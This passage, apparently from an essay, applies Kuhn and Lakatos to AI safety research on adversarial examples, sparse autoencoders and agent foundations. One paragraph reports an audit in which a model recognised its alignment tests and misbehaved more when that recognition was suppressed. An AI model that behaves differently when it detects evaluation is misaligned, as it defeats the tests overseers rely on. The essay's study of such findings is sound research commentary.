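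By that standard the invalid pictures are an anomaly, but so far a minor one. The leading network still makes most of its errors on valid pictures, so researchers can keep improving it without resolving the problem of invalid ones. That would change if scores approached 90%, because invalid pictures might then account for most of the remaining errors. The field could then no longer rely on automatic labels, and a new rule for labelling pictures would amount to a new puzzle.

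### An end without a crisis

Many image researchers moved to language models while the norm-ball problem was unsolved. They still trusted AutoAttack and adversarial training, and they did not leave because of the invalid pictures. Some had already begun building JailbreakBench when Bartoldson's group published its findings in 2024.

One ending that Kuhn describes for a crisis looks similar, in that scientists leave the problem for a later generation with better tools. But they do so after trying hard and failing to solve a problem they consider urgent. Kuhn also mentions paradigms, such as geometric optics, that seemed to solve all their problems, soon stopped producing research questions, and became tools for engineers. AutoAttack has become a routine tool, but the problem it measures remains open.

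Kuhn writes in the postscript that a crisis usually precedes a revolution but does not have to, and that a new instrument or law from one specialty can cause a crisis in another. Language models came largely from outside the community that studied the norm ball. They gave its members a different subject, for which the old methods worked badly, but they did not show that those methods were wrong.

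The outcome is the hardest part to reconcile with Kuhn. In his account, a community gives up one paradigm only when it has another to replace it. The researchers who moved to jailbreaks gave up an exact definition of success and a fairly reliable test, and they now disagree about how to define success and how to test for it. In that respect they returned to something like a pre-paradigm period. The old paradigm has lost members but has not been refuted, and those who stayed still train and test at 8/255.

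### Rival descriptions

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science and one of Kuhn's critics, described science as a competition between research programmes. As Dotan and Milli explain, a programme has core hypotheses, which its members defend, and auxiliary ones, which they revise when observations don't fit. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions that turn out to be correct, and degenerating if they only protect the core hypotheses.

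"Degenerating" is a fair description if the core is the claim that robustness in the norm ball makes systems more secure. When critics found no attacker who had to stay inside the ball, defenders replied that such robustness was necessary though not sufficient. This preserved the claim but yielded no predictions about real attacks. Research into why networks are fragile also used the norm ball, but it made progress. Ilyas and colleagues correctly predicted that a network could learn to recognise real trucks from frogs labelled as trucks, and later researchers calculated the direction of some attacks before running them.

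One could also call the work an engineering benchmark, which would explain why researchers could share a score without a theory. This description fits the leaderboard after 2020 particularly well. ImageNet had a similar role in image recognition, and Dotan and Milli describe how researchers took success on it as a sign that deep learning would succeed elsewhere. Goodfellow had hoped that progress on small perturbations would carry over in a similar way, but by 2018 Gilmer and colleagues had not seen this happen. The term "benchmark" also leaves out the impossibility theorems, the certificates and the experiments on features, through which researchers tried to understand networks and not only to rank them.

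A critique of computer security research suggests a harsher description. In 2017, Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot reviewed attempts to make security research scientific and found that it made little use of practices on which other sciences agree. They complained that researchers confuse proofs about a formal model with evidence about the world, and often fail to check their assumptions by observation. Many papers on the norm ball deserve this criticism. A certificate proves that a model's answer stays the same within a radius, but provides no evidence about what attackers do. Researchers had used the standard rules for years before anyone looked through thousands of phishing pages. Still, claims about robustness within the ball were precise enough to be refuted, and Carlini and others refuted many of them. The researchers could study the problem they had defined scientifically, but they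 had little evidence that it resembled the attacks they said they were preventing.

Dotan and Milli offer a fourth description, in which what counts as progress depends partly on values and resources. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten points better than the runner-up. They argue that this result alone can't explain the rise of deep learning, because neural networks had already won four other image competitions within about sixteen months without having the same effect. ImageNet was also much larger than earlier collections, and its success persuaded people to judge models by what they could do with a great deal of data and computing power. Neural networks do best under those conditions, so they and the new standard gained acceptance together. They add that this standard favours wealthy organisations and leaves out environmental harm.

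Their argument also applies to the robustness leaderboard, which ranks networks by accuracy regardless of how much computation they use. By 2024 the record depended on 300 million synthetic images and a national laboratory's computers. The argument also helps clarify the disagreement over whether adversarial training improves security. Mądry's network makes fewer errors under small perturbations than a network trained without adversarial training, but more errors on unaltered images, and further experiments cannot settle which kind of error should matter more.

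This fourth description can explain the move to language models without appealing to a crisis, since researchers may change subject because money, attention or important new products are elsewhere. This is plausible but needs evidence about the people who moved. Kuhn suggested tracing scientific communities through their conferences, drafts and citations, and the same records could show who stopped working on norm-bounded examples, when, and who was funding them.

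## Do other lines of safety research show the same pattern?

Research on norm-bounded adversarial examples may be an unusual case, so this section compares it with two other lines of safety research. Work on sparse autoencoders also had a shared problem, standard tools and a score that a program could compute. Researchers in agent foundations, a theoretical programme, have had similar trouble explaining its relevance, but they never had a score.

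### A score for sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers try to learn what the values inside a network represent. A single value often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because of superposition, so they look for units that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an extra network that rewrites the values in one layer as a combination of a few features from a long list. Gorton and Lewis used SAEs on ResNet18. For a language model, an SAE might have 65,000 features, with between 20 and 200 active at a time. The SAE learns these features during training, and researchers then read the texts that activate a feature to guess what it represents, such as "Arabic text".

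Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard training objective:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|h\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the layer's original values, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of them, and $h$ is the list of feature strengths. The first term shrinks as the reconstruction becomes more accurate. The second term is the L1 norm of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets that term's weight.

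Researchers also compared finished SAEs by accuracy and sparsity. To measure accuracy, they could put the reconstruction back into the language model and see how much worse the model predicted the next word. Suppose the model's loss is normally 2, rises to 12 when someone sets the layer's values to zero, and is 2.5 with the reconstruction. The SAE has then recovered 9.5 of the 10 points, or 95%. Like robust accuracy, this score requires no human judgement, and most new designs aimed to raise it without using more features.

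A high score doesn't guarantee that the features mean anything. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time and still explain nothing. Realistic SAEs have a milder version of this problem. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can represent a pig with one active feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal except pigs". Someone who used the second feature to detect mammals would miss the pigs.

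Karvonen's group therefore considered the traditional score necessary but not sufficient, much as Carlini's group had said of robustness in the norm ball. Their benchmark has eight measures, including how well a few features detect a known concept and whether deleting one concept leaves others intact. They tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The Matryoshka design did slightly worse on the traditional score but best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity.

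### Tests on useful tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on the team's attempt to use SAEs for something practical. They wanted a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and chose to detect prompts in which a user asks a language model for something harmful. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts were disguised with jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. Others looked harmful but weren't, for example because they only asked the model to repeat a text in capitals.

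The simplest detector was a linear probe, which multiplies each internal value by a weight and adds up the results. It scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training prompts. Detectors with about 20 features could, but they did somewhat worse than the linear probe on the new kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

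The team had expected the opposite, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original values. This lowered their scores by less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on new ones, so the SAE had discarded information needed for the task.

Smith and colleagues found one use for SAEs. They noticed from a feature for question marks that only their harmless training prompts contained questions. They corrected this before the comparison, and the correction also helped the linear probe, so the test was slightly unfair to SAEs. They also acknowledged that "harmful intent" may not be a simple concept inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE might not isolate it.

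Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on a wider range of tasks, using 113 yes-or-no classification problems. For each task, they measured the gain from adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods and picking whichever did best on validation data. With plenty of training data, they picked the SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Average performance didn't improve when training examples were scarce or unbalanced either. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team describe being misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough alternative method. Image researchers had made a similar mistake when they tested defences only against weak attacks.

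Smith's team deprioritised basic SAE research, though they kept SAEs as a tool, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, saying that the team would have made much faster progress if they had measured it by performance on tasks instead of reconstruction and sparsity. The paper also described a recent audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that had misbehaved in 0% of its alignment tests but was recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this recognition by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not provide a better one.

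### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) made the main defence of SAEs in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They noticed that the negative results concerned concepts the researcher had already named, such as harmful intent. SAEs had done better at finding concepts the researcher didn't know to look for, such as those in a headline that predict whether people will click on it. DeepMind's team largely agreed.

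This is a narrower claim than the original hope of making all of a model's internal activity readable. It resembles Gilmer's suggestion that researchers keep the norm ball but give a different reason for studying it. The new claim can still be tested by comparing what SAEs discover with what methods that need less compute discover. Kantamneni and colleagues had already found that ordinary probes could expose faults in a dataset too.

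Others objected to judging research by its performance on tasks. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had invented it. A review, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supported the change but criticized the team for not explaining how a researcher would notice that a task had stopped tracking the real goal.

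SAEBench turned out to have this problem. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls SAEBench the de facto standard and recommends that researchers stop using two of its measures. Both test the effect of deleting the features for a concept, and at some settings an SAE's score got worse the longer it trained. Chanin also trained four similar SAEs three times each. On several measures, a different SAE scored best in each round of training. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four, and 4 of those 7 were the old reconstruction scores. The most reliable of the newer measures uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni's group.

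*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, shows the weakness of the old score more clearly. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variation but found only 7% to 9% of the true features.

Research on SAEs has continued anyway. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 138 studies. It recommends starting with an ordinary probe when researchers know what they want to predict, and sees a stronger case for SAEs when a reusable list of features would help with discovery. It also warns that some tests of feature interpretability give similar scores to trained and untrained networks.

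### A programme without a score

Agent foundations is an attempt to define precisely what it means for any system to reason and act well. Much of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which says it made the subject its focus in 2013. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes one of the field's central problems. Traditional theories of rational action treat an agent as separate from its environment, like someone playing a video game. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world and include the agent itself. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein) lists related problems, such as how to reason about mathematical facts one hasn't yet worked out (logical uncertainty).

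In MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), Abram Demski presented these problems as intellectual puzzles and said he was mostly not trying to connect each one to a particular way that AI could fail. He worried that developers might build powerful systems while still confused about what an agent is. Olsson borrowed his distinction when she defended research on adversarial examples, and noticed that researchers in both fields ran into similar confusions when justifying their work.

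A mathematician can check a proof in agent foundations, but a correct proof doesn't show that its definitions fit real agents. Alex_Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) argued that the work is neither quite science, which tests theories against observations, nor quite mathematics, which doesn't have to describe anything real. A response, *Agent Foundations Paradigmatizing in Math and Science*, concluded from the discussion that people had not settled what the field is. Fernand0's *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations* offered thoughts on what the field could be, "if it turns out to be something".

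In June 2024, MIRI announced that it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team (MIRI, 2024). Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had come to doubt that such work would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. They did not cite a failed experiment. The team's members planned to continue as independent researchers.

### The three cases compared

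| | Norm-bounded examples | Sparse autoencoders | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem, and why | Image researchers, because a program could label every altered picture | Interpretability researchers, who hoped to find the concepts a model uses | Theorists at MIRI, who thought existing ideas of agency were confused |
| Measure of progress | Robust accuracy | Reconstruction and sparsity, then SAEBench | None that everyone accepts |
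| Check against the purpose | Searches for real attackers, from 2018 | Comparisons with simpler methods on useful tasks, mostly from 2025 | No agreed test |
| What followed | Some researchers changed their justification, and many carried on | DeepMind's team cut back, and others emphasised discovery | MIRI let its team go for lack of time, not because of a test |
| What outlasted the original formulation or programme | PGD, adaptive attacks and explicit threat models | Trained SAEs for exploration, and the 113 tasks | The open questions, and researchers who continued independently |

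The first two cases differ more than the table suggests. Robust accuracy has an exact definition, but people disagree about whether it matters. For SAEs, most would agree that finding a model's concepts matters, but nobody can define success exactly, and Smith and colleagues were unsure whether a model has one true set of concepts. Better measures could therefore bring SAE research closer to its purpose, whereas a stronger version of AutoAttack would estimate robust accuracy more precisely without making the threat model more realistic.

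The checks also differed in difficulty. DeepMind's team could test SAEs with a few thousand prompts and a model it already had, and it did so two years after the first prominent SAE results on language models. Testing whether the norm ball served its security purpose required finding out what criminals do, and Apruzzese's group did not publish its study of phishing pages until 2022. Agent foundations is meant to help with future systems, so a decisive test may not be possible until those systems exist.

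The cases also aren't independent. Jan Leike, who worked on DeepMind's gridworlds, and Gabriel Goh, who had found a possible flaw in the experiment with relabelled frogs, co-wrote a paper on scaling up SAEs. Some SAE researchers may have demanded strong comparisons early because they knew what had happened to image defences. All three cases are also easy to compare because people argued publicly about their relevance. A line of research whose score had tracked its purpose from the start would have given people less to argue about, so these three can't show how common the problem is.
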